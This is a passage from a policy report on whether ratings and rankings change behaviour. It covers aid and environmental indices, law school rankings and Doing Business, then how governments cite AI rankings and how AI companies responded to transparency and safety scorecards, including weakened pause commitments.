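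### Changes in disclosure

The Aid Transparency Index is one of the closest older parallels to the AI scorecards. It scores governments and development banks on what they publish about their aid. Its publisher, Publish What You Fund, is a small British nonprofit with no formal power over any of them.

Honig and Weaver (2019), in *A Race to the Top?*, compared donors' transparency before and after they joined the Aid Transparency Index, using data from 2006 to 2013, and conducted over 150 interviews between 2010 and 2017. They concluded that the index influenced donors, mainly through professional norms, learning within the agencies and peer pressure. A well-run index may therefore not need much public attention, as long as the right officials care about it.

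The publisher's process probably helps change behaviour. Publish What You Fund (2025) says it scores donors in two stages and gives them feedback, and that this prompted some agencies to share detailed spending information for the first time. This is the publisher's own account of its success, but the process gives officials specific problems to fix before the final score comes out. FLI's letter grades give a company much less to act on, although its report includes recommendations.

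More disclosure doesn't necessarily mean better aid, because a donor can publish excellent data about a project that helps nobody. In *The promise – and pitfalls – of the Aid Transparency Index*, Weaver (2020) praised the effort needed to assess 47 donors on 35 indicators, but called for more support so that the index could lead to better and more accountable aid.

Influence also didn't guarantee the index an income. *Aid Transparency Index canceled for 2026* (Ainsworth, 2025) reports that Publish What You Fund cancelled the 2026 edition in March 2025 because it lacked funds. It revived the edition by switching to paid subscriptions, according to SDG Communicator's *Navigating the transparency dilemma* (2025). The switch may have saved a useful index, but it would create a conflict of interest if the subscribers included the donors being rated.

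### Changes in pollution

The best evidence of a change in outcomes comes from research on KLD, an American company that rated firms for investors who wanted to avoid irresponsible ones. In the early 2000s KLD began rating many more firms. *How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) used this expansion to study how several hundred firms reacted to their environmental ratings.

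Firms that got poor ratings later improved their environmental performance more than other firms did. The difference came mainly from firms in highly regulated industries and firms that still had cheap ways to improve. KLD's expansion to more firms makes the study more convincing because individual firms didn't choose when KLD would start rating them. But a firm that gets a poor rating after an unusually dirty year may improve the next year anyway, and studies of this kind can't easily rule that out completely.

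Sharkey and Bromley (2015) found a broader effect on firms' yearly toxic emissions. Firms that KLD began rating between 2001 and 2004 responded regardless of the rating they got, according to Chicago Booth's *One way to tame polluters*. Unrated firms also cut emissions as KLD rated more of their peers, perhaps because they expected to be rated next. They did so only in highly regulated industries, where managers may have worried that a bad reputation would attract regulators.

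The two studies don't fully agree on whether a poor rating matters more than simply being rated. The trafficking results suggest that both can matter, since countries with good ratings acted more often than unrated ones, and those with the worst ratings acted most often.

KLD's ratings weren't especially accurate. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel found that its lists of environmental "concerns" summarised firms' past performance fairly well. Firms with more concerns also had slightly more pollution and more violations in later years. But the lists of "strengths" didn't predict pollution or violations. A manager who wanted more strengths could therefore have spent money on things that made little difference to pollution.

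### When people work on the score

An influential rating gives people a reason to improve their score in whatever way is easiest. In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder brought the idea of reactivity, that people change their behaviour when they are measured, into the study of rankings. They studied how the annual U.S. News & World Report ranking affected American law schools, relying largely on interviews at the schools.

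Espeland and Sauder found that law schools moved money towards whatever the magazine's ranking counted. Some gave more scholarships to applicants with high test scores and fewer to those with financial need. Others admitted students with lower scores to part-time programmes, because the ranking counted only the scores of full-time students. Some gave their unemployed graduates temporary jobs, which raised the schools' employment rates.

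Some of these changes were real, such as recruiting students with higher test scores. But students with less money may be worse off as a result, and the legal education may be no better. A school's rank could also affect its later rank, because U.S. News asked academics and lawyers to rate schools' reputations, and people who knew little about a school could base their answers on its previous rank.

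Deans had little choice about joining this competition, and even one who privately thought the ranking was nonsense might have to spend money on it. Applicants, employers, former students and university presidents all paid attention to the ranking, so a school that ignored it could lose good students to one that didn't. Small differences in score could move a school several places.

Doing Business had a different problem, because the rules it measured could have little to do with how businesses operated. Doshi and colleagues describe a World Bank study that compared the official rules with what firms reported. Some firms in low-ranked countries got construction permits faster than firms in high-ranked ones. A government could improve its rank by changing the law without changing how its officials treated businesses. Doshi and colleagues looked for systematic gaming of the ranking and found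 none, though they didn't assess whether the reforms were any good.

Governments could also try to influence the publisher, as Indian officials did when they lobbied the Bank's team for a better score. In 2018 the Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, said that the Bank had manipulated its rankings to hurt Chile's socialist government, and then retracted the claim. In *Why the World Bank Should Ditch the "Doing Business" Rankings*, Sandefur and Wadhwa considered deliberate manipulation unlikely but didn't find the numbers credible.

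Three years later, the law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank had hired to investigate, found that staff had altered data under pressure from senior managers. China ranked 78th in the 2018 edition but should have ranked 85th. At the time, the Bank was asking its member countries, including China, for more capital. WilmerHale also found improper changes in the 2020 edition that helped Saudi Arabia. Azerbaijan ranked 34th in that edition but would have ranked 28th with correct data. The Bank ended Doing Business in September 2021.

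The ranking's influence probably contributed to its downfall, since there would have been no reason to move China up seven places if governments and investors had ignored the ranking. An audit would be most useful for the most influential rankings, and it should cover both the data and how the publisher handles complaints from those it rates.

### What the influential rankings had in common

The table compares the five cases. The costs are rough judgements, because the studies mostly didn't measure them.

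| Rating | What it rated | Cost of a better score | Who could punish a low score | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trafficking tiers | Governments' efforts against trafficking | Moderate: passing and defending a new law | The United States (rarely), voters, campaigners | Laws |
| Doing Business | Business regulations | Often low: removing a fee or procedure | Investors, donors, political opponents | Regulations |
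| Aid Transparency Index | What donors publish | Low to moderate: staff time and data systems | Peers and senior officials | Disclosure |
| KLD's environmental ratings | Firms' environmental record | Low for some firms, high for others | Investors, and perhaps regulators | Toxic emissions |
| U.S. News law school ranking | Reputation, admissions and jobs, among other things | Low for tricks, high for better teaching | Applicants, employers, university leaders | Spending, admissions and reported figures |

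The accuracy of these ratings seems to matter less than what the rated organisations could do about their scores. Kelley and Simmons describe the trafficking tiers as "hardly scientific", and people disputed most of the other ratings too. But governments could pass a law or remove a fee, aid agencies could publish a dataset, and the firms with cheap ways to cut pollution improved the most.

Each rating also reached someone who mattered to the people in charge. That person didn't need the power to impose a fine. Professional peers seem to have been enough for aid agencies, and the United States rarely punished countries over trafficking. But the threat of punishment probably helped in some cases, since KLD's ratings had more effect in highly regulated industries.

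All five publishers also updated their scores, so an improvement could earn credit later. For example, Pakistan's interior ministry publicly celebrated when the State Department took the country off its watch list. None of the studies compares a regular rating with a one-time rating, so it is hard to tell how much repeating a rating matters.

These conditions come mostly from rankings that succeeded, which is a serious weakness. Researchers tend to study famous rankings, which usually became famous because people paid attention to them. Kelley and Simmons cite a 2008 survey that counted 178 indicators of countries' performance. Many of the less famous ones may have met the same conditions and changed nothing.

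If the conditions are roughly right, AI companies should be quicker to publish a missing policy than to spend heavily on security. Wang and colleagues point out that companies control their scores on the White House commitments by deciding what to publish, which makes disclosure an especially easy way to raise them. The conditions are less useful for predicting whether a poor safety grade would worry investors or customers, because that depends on how much they care about safety.

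### Praise that backfired

KLD's earliest ratings don't fit this pattern. In *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022), researchers who studied the ratings KLD issued in the early 1990s reported that firms with favourable ratings went on to perform worse. The firms had some control over their performance, and the ratings were meant to reach investors, so under the conditions above, highly rated firms should have tried to protect their ratings, as Tier 1 countries seem to have done.

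One possible explanation is that many investors at the time thought companies should concentrate on profits, so praise for being responsible might have made a firm seem to be wasting shareholders' money. Managers could also have decided they had done enough, or some firms could have been rated after an unusually good year and then returned to normal. Only the first explanation predicts that firms under more pressure from shareholders would cut back the most.

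If investors were the reason, the conditions need a correction, because the important audience a rating reaches must also want what the rating rewards. The trafficking ratings had an advantage, since hardly any government wants to defend trafficking in public. With AI safety, some investors would welcome a high grade as a sign of competent management, but others might take it as a sign that the company was moving too slowly. A company that heard mostly from the second group could respond to a good grade by doing less on safety.

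## How governments use AI rankings

Governments often quote AI rankings, but showing that a ranking has changed what a government does is much harder. India has responded to a poor rank from one publisher by citing a good one from another, and Saudi Arabia has made ranks official targets. Some researchers think rankings matter more for how they shape ideas about the purpose of AI policy, though the evidence for this is weaker.

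### India picks its ranking

In 2024 two members of India's lower house of parliament, K. Subbarayan and V. Selvaraj, asked the government "whether it is a fact that India stands at 80th spot" out of 174 countries on the AI Preparedness Index, and if so, how it had reacted. Their description matches the IMF's index, though they didn't name the IMF. The government's answer, dated 27 November 2024, is in the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *AI Preparedness Index* (2024).

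Jitin Prasada, the junior minister who answered, neither confirmed nor disputed the 80th place. He wrote that "the most reliable ranking in AI" put India among the top countries, but didn't name that ranking. He said that Stanford ranked India first for AI skill penetration (how common AI skills are among workers) and among the top four countries overall. He also said that India had the largest share of projects on GitHub, a platform for sharing code, at 24.19%. The rest of his answer described government programmes.

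The MPs' figure may have been wrong, since Levy Yeyati lists India as 65th on the IMF's index. Prasada could have corrected it, or explained why he trusted the index less than other indices. He had a reasonable case, because the IMF's index relies on broad statistics such as fixed telephone lines.

The conflict between the two publishers' rankings came up again at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026. Digital Watch's *AI Power Play, No Referees* (2026) contains the transcript of a panel that included IMF managing director Kristalina Georgieva and India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw. Georgieva divided countries into those that make AI happen, those that watch it happen and those that wonder what is happening. She named the United States, Denmark and Singapore as the top three on the IMF's index, and put India and Saudi Arabia among the stronger emerging economies. The moderator,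 Ian Bremmer, then told Vaishnaw that India was "clearly in the second grouping".

Vaishnaw replied that India was clearly in the first. "I don't know what the IMF criteria has been," he said, but he said that Stanford ranked India third for AI penetration, preparedness and talent, then corrected the talent rank to second. Georgieva had described the IMF's four criteria a few minutes earlier, and the MPs had listed them in their question to his ministry.

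Business Standard's *India is in top tier of AI economies, not second rung* (2026) attributed the "second category" remark to Georgieva. According to NDTV's *'It Was The Moderator'* (2026), she told an interviewer that "the moderator was speculating" and that the IMF considers India one of the major forces in developing AI. The Indian government's notice, Digital India's *India in first bouquet of AI Nations, focused on diffusion and ROI* (2026), used the minister's claim as its headline. The dispute was therefore about an informal grouping, and Bremmer had guessed India's place in it.

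### What Stanford had measured

Vaishnaw also described Stanford's results inaccurately. Fattorini and colleagues say their tool measures "AI vibrancy", while "preparedness" is the IMF's term. The seven pillars that AI Spectrum India lists for the tool include talent but not preparedness or penetration, so he may have been quoting India's rank on talent.

He may have used "AI penetration" to mean skill penetration, on which India's official press bureau, PIB, also puts the country near the top. But a country can have many workers with AI skills and still make little use of AI. Georgieva had made a similar distinction on the panel, saying AI matters less if it isn't changing the economy.

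India did come third overall in Stanford's latest ranking, ahead of South Korea, according to Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* (2025). But its score was closer to 16th-placed Brazil's than to China's. If these scores define a first group at all, it probably contains only the United States, or the United States and China.

Prasada's claim that India ranked in the "top four" was accurate when he made it, but Stanford has since revised its method. Outlook Business reports that the new edition ranks India seventh for 2023, the year the earlier ranking covered.

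Stanford and the IMF could both be roughly right about India. Stanford's tool uses national totals, which favor countries with very large populations. Georgieva said that China, despite its strong capabilities, was too big to rank near the top of the IMF's index, and the same presumably applies to India. Stanford's tool is more relevant to whether India can be a major supplier of AI, while the IMF's index is more relevant to whether most of the country is ready to use it.

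Vaishnaw's better arguments didn't depend on a ranking. He described a shared pool of about 38,000 GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models), which Indian users can rent for roughly a third of the usual cost, and a plan to train 10 million people. He also argued that a country doesn't need the largest models because fairly small ones can do 95% of the necessary work. India's rank on either index is little evidence for or against that claim.

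### Saudi Arabia's targets

The *National Strategy for Data & AI*, which Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority, SDAIA, published in October 2020, lists nine targets for 2030. Two are to rank in the top 10 of an "Open data index" and in the top 20 for peer-reviewed publications on data and AI. Six are quantities, such as basic training for about 40% of the workforce and around 300 start-ups. The last is a "high maturity" of legislation, which would be hard to measure.

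A third target, to rank among the top 15 countries in AI, is better known but harder to trace. Sharma's *Saudi Arabia unveils national strategy for data and AI* reported it from the launch, and Saudipedia's *National Strategy for Data and AI (NSDAI)* (2025) lists it with the other two. *Introducing Saudi Arabia's National Strategy for Data and AI*, by the consultancy Access Partnership, attaches it to the strategy's "ambition" objective, for which the strategy's text gives no number. Levy Yeyati also quotes it, though he misdates the strategy to 2024. The launch press release, Business Wire's *Saudi Arabia Sets out Strategy to Become a World Leader*, mentions only an aim to rank among the top data-driven economies. The target seems genuine, but it may come from the launch event or a fuller version of the strategy.

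None of these accounts names the index that will determine whether Saudi Arabia has reached the top 15, so in 2030 officials could choose whichever ranking puts the country high enough. The open data target is similarly vague, because more than one organisation has ranked countries on open data.

Rank targets also depend on what other countries do. Saudi researchers could double their output and still fall in the publications ranking if output elsewhere grew faster. The government has more control over the training target, and a Saudi citizen could more easily tell whether the government had met it.

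But a rank target can accompany a useful policy. SDAIA planned to publish data from selected ministries first, then make all government data open by default after 2025, with exceptions for security and privacy. If it did so, companies and researchers could benefit regardless of the country's rank. The publications target is easier to pursue badly, by producing more weak papers, although the strategy calls for high-quality ones.

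### Publicising 11th place

Saudi Arabia came 11th in the Global Index for AI Safety, which Yi Zeng's Beijing group released in February 2025. Economy Middle East reported the result under the headline *Saudi Arabia ranks first regionally, 11th globally in AI safety*. The article gives the number of countries in the index, 40, only well below the headline, and it doesn't give the number in the region. Placing 11th out of 40 is a good result, but "11th globally" suggests a longer list.

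According to Economy Middle East, Saudi Arabia attributed its rank to its research, its governance framework and its part in the AI summits in Britain and Seoul. It claimed to have produced 8.3% of all published research on AI safety. China and the United States each wrote over 28% of the papers the index counted. If the shares don't overlap, the other 38 countries wrote less than 44%, and Saudi Arabia would have written about a fifth of that. This is surprisingly high and worth checking.

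The article also doesn't mention that Saudi Arabia was not among the nine countries with a national AI safety body, or that it scored zero on existential safety, as did most of the others. The index mostly measures research, cybersecurity laws and attendance at international meetings, but a reader could reasonably take the headline to mean that the country is well protected against dangerous AI.

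Saudi institutions and media have publicised other publishers' results in the same way. Saudi Gazette's *Stanford lists Saudi Arabia among the first countries* (2024) reported that Stanford had listed the kingdom among the first countries to develop an AI strategy, and presented this as confirmation that the government's wider reform plan was succeeding. Publishing a strategy early is little evidence of whether it works. In August 2026, *World Bank 2026 Report Highlights Saudi Arabia's Progress in AI Investment* (2026), from the Saudi communications ministry (MCIT), publicised a top-10 place for private AI investment and credited the country's leadership.

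Each of these results covers a different topic, so they don't show whether Saudi Arabia is approaching the top 15. A government that quotes a good safety result one year and a good investment result the next can appear to be making steady progress even if no single index shows any.

### How an index can frame the problem

A ranking can also influence governments that never set a target. Erkkilä argues that AI indices carry a "policy script", meaning a diagnosis of a problem and a set of remedies. The diagnosis is that countries are competing for skilled people and data. The remedies are to attract talent, open up data, fund research and make life easier for innovative companies.

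He traces this script to the way publishers build their indices. A small organisation that wants to rank many countries can rarely afford to collect new data, so it uses existing statistics. Many of these come from bodies that measure economic competitiveness, so the new index also favours competitive economies. A government with a low score must then become more competitive to raise it, whether or not a lack of competitiveness is its main problem with AI.

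To test this, Erkkilä mapped the data sources of seven indices. Four were established measures of competitiveness, innovation, talent and human capital that their publishers had begun to present as relevant to AI. The other three were specifically about AI: the Government AI Readiness Index, the Global AI Index and an index of cities.

The overlap was large, with ten organisations supplying 87% of the data in the competitiveness, innovation and talent indices, and the World Economic Forum alone supplying 42%. In the version of the Government AI Readiness Index he examined, only three of the 42 indicators were specific to AI: whether a country had an AI strategy, how many AI start-ups worth over a billion dollars it had and how many AI papers it published. The cities index had no AI-specific indicators. It treated "diversity", a social question, partly as a matter of recruitment, measuring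 how open a country's immigration policy was to highly skilled people.

Ethics fitted this approach badly. In 2020 Oxford Insights tried out a separate index of responsible AI use in 34 countries, and the United States and the United Kingdom, which were near the top of its main ranking, scored poorly. Erkkilä points out that including these results could have changed the main ranking considerably. Oxford Insights said in its 2020 report that responsible use is hard to quantify and that global data on it is scarce. It left the index out of the 2021 edition and said it would publish it separately in 2022.

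The Global AI Index is a partial exception. It took 72% of its data from companies, including counts of AI engineers on LinkedIn, so it had much more to do with AI. But its publisher still organised it around talent, infrastructure and research. This suggests that borrowed data isn't the only reason for the similarity. Publishers may also emphasise talent because countries need skilled people to build and use AI.

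Erkkilä's analysis is also becoming dated. Oxford Insights has since redesigned its index, and the Global Index on Responsible AI, which measures rights and governance, first came out a year after his study, so governments can now choose to follow different criteria.

The main gap is that Erkkilä studied indices and their accompanying reports, not government decisions. He acknowledges that national strategies stress ethics as well as competitiveness, which suggests that governments have not simply adopted the indices' focus on competitiveness.

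The two rank targets in the Saudi strategy are direct evidence that indices influenced it, but their influence on the rest of the document is harder to prove. SDAIA describes governments and companies around the world as competing for data scientists, and promises welcoming immigration policies, open data and "the most welcoming legislation" for AI businesses. The language about talent is consistent with influence from indices, but an oil exporter trying to diversify its economy might well have chosen all of this without them. The strategy also promises ethical standards, though partly because investors want stable rules.

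### Do states "invest for the index"?

Levy Yeyati makes the stronger claim that, because scores affect reputation and funding, governments "invest for the index" and neglect their citizens' needs. If he is right, a badly designed index could waste a lot of public money. The table lists his examples alongside any evidence that a ranking prompted them.

| Case | Levy Yeyati's account | Evidence that a ranking was the reason |
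|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Set ranks as national targets | Good: two ranks are in the strategy's text |
| United Arab Emirates | Created AI ministries and recruited foreign talent, partly to rise in innovation rankings | Plausible, but he cites no official statement of this motive |
| Singapore | Moved AI governance to the centre of government | Weak: he doesn't name a ranking that prompted it |
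| European Union | Good scores for preparedness reinforced its ambition to regulate AI | Weak: the main proposal came before the indices he names |
| United States | Good scores for commercialisation reinforced its focus on venture capital | Weak: the focus is decades older than the index |
| Several Latin American countries | Published strategies, often in English, to be more visible to indices | Anecdotal, as he says himself |

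The two indices Levy Yeyati mentions in his European example can't have prompted the proposal for the AI Act, though they might have encouraged officials later. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, but the IMF's index uses data from 2023 and AGILE began in 2024. Levy Yeyati also writes that perceived gaps in readiness partly motivated the Act. Europe could have scored low on some indices and high on others, but if either result can explain the same law, the explanation is hard to test.

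However, he also reports that Brazil and Chile invested in AI frameworks based on ethics and rights even though this did little for their ranks. He presents this as a failure of the rankings to reward good policy, and it may be one, but it also shows that governments don't always invest to raise their rank.

Levy Yeyati says that some Latin American governments published AI strategies with negligible budgets to gain visibility in indices such as Oxford Insights'. This would be a cheap way to gain points. But he doesn't name the countries, so the claim is hard to check, and a government might also publish a strategy in English to reach investors or aid donors.

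Even the Saudi case only partly supports the claim that governments invest for the index. The rank target shows that the government wants a higher rank, and the Taiwanese official's remark about the bottlenecks keeping the island out of the top ten shows the same for Taiwan. Proving that a government invested for the index would require evidence that it moved money or staff towards an indicator and away from something more useful. India's committee for improving its Doing Business rank came nearer to this, because its proposals followed the indicators closely.

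Changes in an index's method, such as Oxford Insights' 2025 redesign, offer a better test. If governments invest to raise their rank, those that have publicly committed to a higher rank should now do more about the newly added topics than similar governments that haven't. If both groups act alike, the rankings probably matter less than Levy Yeyati thinks.

### Being cited and changing a law

A mention in an official record is weak evidence of influence. Prasada cited both Stanford and GitHub in his answer to parliament, but the cabinet had approved the largest programme he listed, the IndiaAI Mission, on 7 March 2024, more than eight months earlier. He was using the rankings to defend an existing policy.

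The same test should apply to company scorecards in Washington, Brussels and London. If a legislator quotes FLI's grades at a hearing, that is some evidence of influence, because the grades have reached someone with power. Much better evidence would be a later draft of the bill that required something the index measures, with the sponsor giving the index as the reason. For a vote, the best evidence would be a member who changed sides and credited the scorecard. It is unclear whether FLI's index, SaferAI's ratings or the Foundation Model Transparency Index has met either standard.

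A resemblance between a law and a scorecard is weak evidence that the scorecard influenced the law, because scorecards often borrow from governments. SaferAI scored the safety frameworks that companies had promised at an official summit in Seoul, and Wang and colleagues took their indicators from commitments made to the White House. A later law on safety frameworks could resemble both scorecards because it developed from the same commitments.

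FLI also campaigns directly for AI regulation, which makes the influence of its grades even harder to isolate. A legislator who adopts one of FLI's ideas may have got it from a meeting or an advertisement without ever looking at the grades. Interviews with legislative staff could help, especially if researchers asked what had changed in a draft, and why, before mentioning any scorecard.

FLI's grades are a small component of the safety ranking in which Saudi Arabia celebrated 11th place, though the kingdom got no points from that component. The grades therefore contributed indirectly to a result that at least one government publicised, but this is much weaker influence than a change in policy.

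## How AI companies have responded to being graded

Some AI companies have disclosed more because of scorecards, mainly when a publisher asked them specific questions. There is much less evidence that grades have made companies more careful. The four companies at the top of FLI's index have all weakened promises to pause development, two of them after FLI had graded them three times.

### Three years of transparency scores

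The Foundation Model Transparency Index has the longest record of any company scorecard. Its average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The way it measures openness also changed over those years, so the scores alone don't show how much more or less open companies became.

The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored ten companies on information that was already public. The 2024 edition kept the same 100 indicators, but companies were asked to write reports for it, and 14 did. Wan and colleagues report that companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators each. These disclosures earned AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer about half of their points.

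This is the best evidence that an AI scorecard has changed what companies do, because the new information appeared in reports that the researchers had requested. Some of it took little effort to provide, though. For example, several companies clarified that they don't use human labour to create training data.

The 2025 edition is much harder to compare with the others. Only nine of its indicators are unchanged, and 55 are new. The researchers also made some of the rest stricter. A company could once get a point for a description as vague as "text generation", but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model for.

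The researchers also scored a different set of companies. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5 points, while the five companies that left had averaged over 60. The nine companies in both editions lost only five or six points on average, so about two thirds of the 17-point fall in the average score came from the change in companies.

Stricter indicators could explain much of the rest, but some companies did become more secretive. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but didn't name a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, and Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4.

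Six companies appear in all three editions:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 67–75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |

AI21 Labs gained the most, but all of its gain came by 2024, the first year it wrote its own report. The table gives a range for its 2024 score because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports only that the company lost fewer than ten points after that. In one passage, Wan and colleagues give Anthropic 43 and Meta 28 for 2025, but the overall average they report matches only scores of 46 and 31.

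In 2025 the companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, compared with 25 for those whose reports the researchers had to write. This is partly because only a company can supply some of the information, such as its organisation chart. But the companies that wrote their own reports also seem to be more open in general. They averaged 4.6 points on six indicators that anyone can check, such as whether a model's weights are public, compared with 3.5 for the others.

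The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM. One company that declined said it didn't see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third said this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for companies that focus on business customers, but the three highest scorers all focus on business customers.

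By contrast, IBM's score rose from 64 to 95. Nearly all of its disclosures follow the format of the examples in the researchers' template, so it was clearly trying to raise its score. But the disclosures were still useful. IBM reported that its model cost about $10 million to build, and Writer was the only other company to give such a figure.

There doesn't seem to be a 2026 edition as of early December. When one appears, it may be hard to interpret. The researchers aligned their 2025 indicators with the template the EU requires developers to use to summarise their training data, so if companies disclose more about their data, the law will be the most likely reason.

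### Avoiding the bottom of the table

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI. In 2025 all five scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to seek a high one.

The earlier scores fit this idea. The gap between the highest and lowest scores among the five companies shrank from 42 points in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 15 in 2025, as Amazon rose from the bottom and Meta fell from the top. Wan and colleagues place the five fourth to eighth, but Meta was ninth, one point behind DeepSeek. Even so, five companies placed at random among 13 would finish this close together only about 3% of the time.

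They may also score alike because they withhold the same information. Google told the researchers that disclosing how much computing power it used could create security risks and help competitors work out its methods. Anthropic cited protecting its competitive advantage and intellectual property as its reason for withholding information on 27 of the 100 indicators. Copyright lawsuits give developers another reason to say little about their training data.

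Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* attributes the scores mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, and less to industry-wide incentives. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything if it wants to. But customers probably influence that choice. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, while the seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30. IBM advertises its models as trustworthy, so it might have disclosed a lot even without an index.

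### Who answers FLI's survey

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) runs its survey only for its index, so answering it is a direct response to being graded. The table shows which companies answered in the three latest editions. The July 2025 data come from *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025), and the data for the other two editions come from FLI's full reports.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
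|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | No | No | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not rated | No | No |
| Mistral | Not rated | Not rated | No |
| Total | 3 of 7 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 9 |

Cumming wrote in the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) December 2025 press release that five companies had taken part "for the first time". Three of them had already answered in July, so only the total was new. It then stayed at five because Meta joined and xAI dropped out. FLI reports that this was the first time xAI had not answered, and gives no reason.

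Survey answers can be informative. Google DeepMind used the survey to share its internal whistleblowing policy, and Z.ai said it had an internal strategy for existential risk but no public one. But companies earn credit just for replying, so a higher response rate doesn't necessarily mean safer practice.

### Which advice companies followed

In July 2025 OpenAI was the only company with a published whistleblowing policy, according to the Future of Life Institute (FLI). By December Anthropic had promised to publish one, and by July 2026 it had done so. FLI may well have contributed to this, since nearly half of its survey questions are about whistleblowing. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires large developers to give their staff an anonymous channel for raising concerns. The law would better explain why a company writes a policy than why it publishes one.

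The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had less success with most of its other advice. In December 2025 it urged Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to publish safety frameworks and whistleblowing policies. Seven months later none of them had published either, and FLI repeated the advice. It also again told Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to make their danger thresholds measurable.

Its clearest success was getting Meta to answer the survey, which was probably the easiest item on the list. Research on older rankings would predict this. Seven months is a short time to overhaul a company's safety testing, but it should be enough to publish a whistleblowing policy.

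It is unclear whether any company has publicly credited FLI's index with a change in policy. FLI's own lists of companies' progress include no such statement, although one would be good publicity for the index.

### Weaker promises to pause

The table compares earlier and current promises at the four leading companies, as the Future of Life Institute quotes or summarises them.

| Company | Earlier promise | Current position | When it changed |
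|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause or delay whenever it can't meet its own safety procedures | Delay as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead | February 2026 |
| OpenAI | Release only models whose risk is "medium" or lower after safeguards | Halt development at the "Critical" threshold until it has specified safeguards, but possibly adjust requirements if a competitor is less careful | April 2025 |
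| Google DeepMind | Put development or release on hold | No commitment to pause | 2025, in two steps |
| Meta | Stop development at the "Critical" threshold, and don't release at "High" | Continue with safeguards in both cases | April 2026 |

Anthropic gave the fullest explanation. It argued that the danger depends on what several developers do, so taking strong precautions regardless of competitors could be counterproductive. If a careful company stops, careless ones may end up with the most powerful models. This is a reasonable concern, but it means the promise is weakest in a close race, when companies have the most reason to cut corners.

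OpenAI's exception lets it relax its requirements only if doing so doesn't increase the overall risk of severe harm, it discloses this publicly, and its safeguards remain more protective than its competitor's. FLI's evidence sheets don't include a reason from Google DeepMind or Meta. The threat of fines under a Californian law may also have made companies warier of firm promises, although OpenAI's change came before the law passed.

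These retreats are evidence against a strong effect from grading, but they don't rule out a weaker one. OpenAI changed its policy when FLI had published only one edition of its index, so the index had little time to influence the company. The companies might also have retreated further without public criticism.

FLI didn't penalize the retreats much in its grades either. Anthropic's and Meta's grades for safety frameworks rose in the July 2026 edition, the first after they weakened their promises. Anthropic had also promised to publish regular risk reports and to pay for a roughly yearly outside review of whether it follows its policy. Reviewers could reasonably give credit for these changes, but a company looking only at its grade would see little reason to restore its old promise.

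FLI doesn't expect grades to be enough. Its president, Max Tegmark, blamed the poor results in December 2025 on a lack of regulation, according to Fortune. The July 2026 report concludes that safety can no longer depend on companies governing themselves. Axios similarly concluded from the report that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a durable replacement.

### Laws and other explanations

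The wording of several changes to companies' frameworks suggests that the law prompted them, rather than the index. Anthropic has a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework", which it updated in March 2026. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. These figures match those in SB 53, and Anthropic calls them the statutory thresholds.

In its April 2026 framework, Meta promises a way to report any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk. SB 53 uses almost the same words. Wan and colleagues likewise connect Google's decision to add harmful manipulation to its framework with the Code of Practice, the EU's voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. The code lists manipulation as a major risk.

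The Future of Life Institute itself links the latest framework updates to approaching American and European deadlines. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also require companies to publish frameworks, and the Illinois law requires a yearly independent audit. The institute now prints the relevant parts of these laws next to its indicators to help reviewers. As the index and the laws overlap more, it becomes harder to tell which one a company is responding to.

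Older promises also make it harder to tell whether an index caused a change. xAI published its final framework in August 2025, a month after the second edition of FLI's index, but the company had promised a framework at the Seoul summit in 2024 and published a draft in February 2025. Mistral made the same promise in Seoul and still has no framework, so the promise alone wasn't enough.

Lawsuits could make AI companies both safer and less transparent. Families are suing OpenAI and Google over deaths that they blame on chatbots, which gives both companies a strong reason to improve their safeguards whatever grades they get. But Wan and colleagues suggest that reporting a model's risks could make a company easier to sue.

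### Meta's rise from sixth to fourth

Meta's rise between December 2025 and July 2026 is the most visible improvement on FLI's index. The timeline shows many other events around the same time.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Meta updates its safety framework; FLI ranks it fifth of seven, with 1.06 points |
| December 2025 | FLI ranks Meta sixth of eight, with 1.10 points, and advises it to answer the survey and protect whistleblowers |
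| January 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect |
| 7 April 2026 | Meta publishes a new framework, which adds loss of control as a risk and drops the "Stop" rule |
| 20 April 2026 | FLI sends out its survey, and Meta answers for the first time |
| 3 June 2026 | FLI stops collecting evidence |
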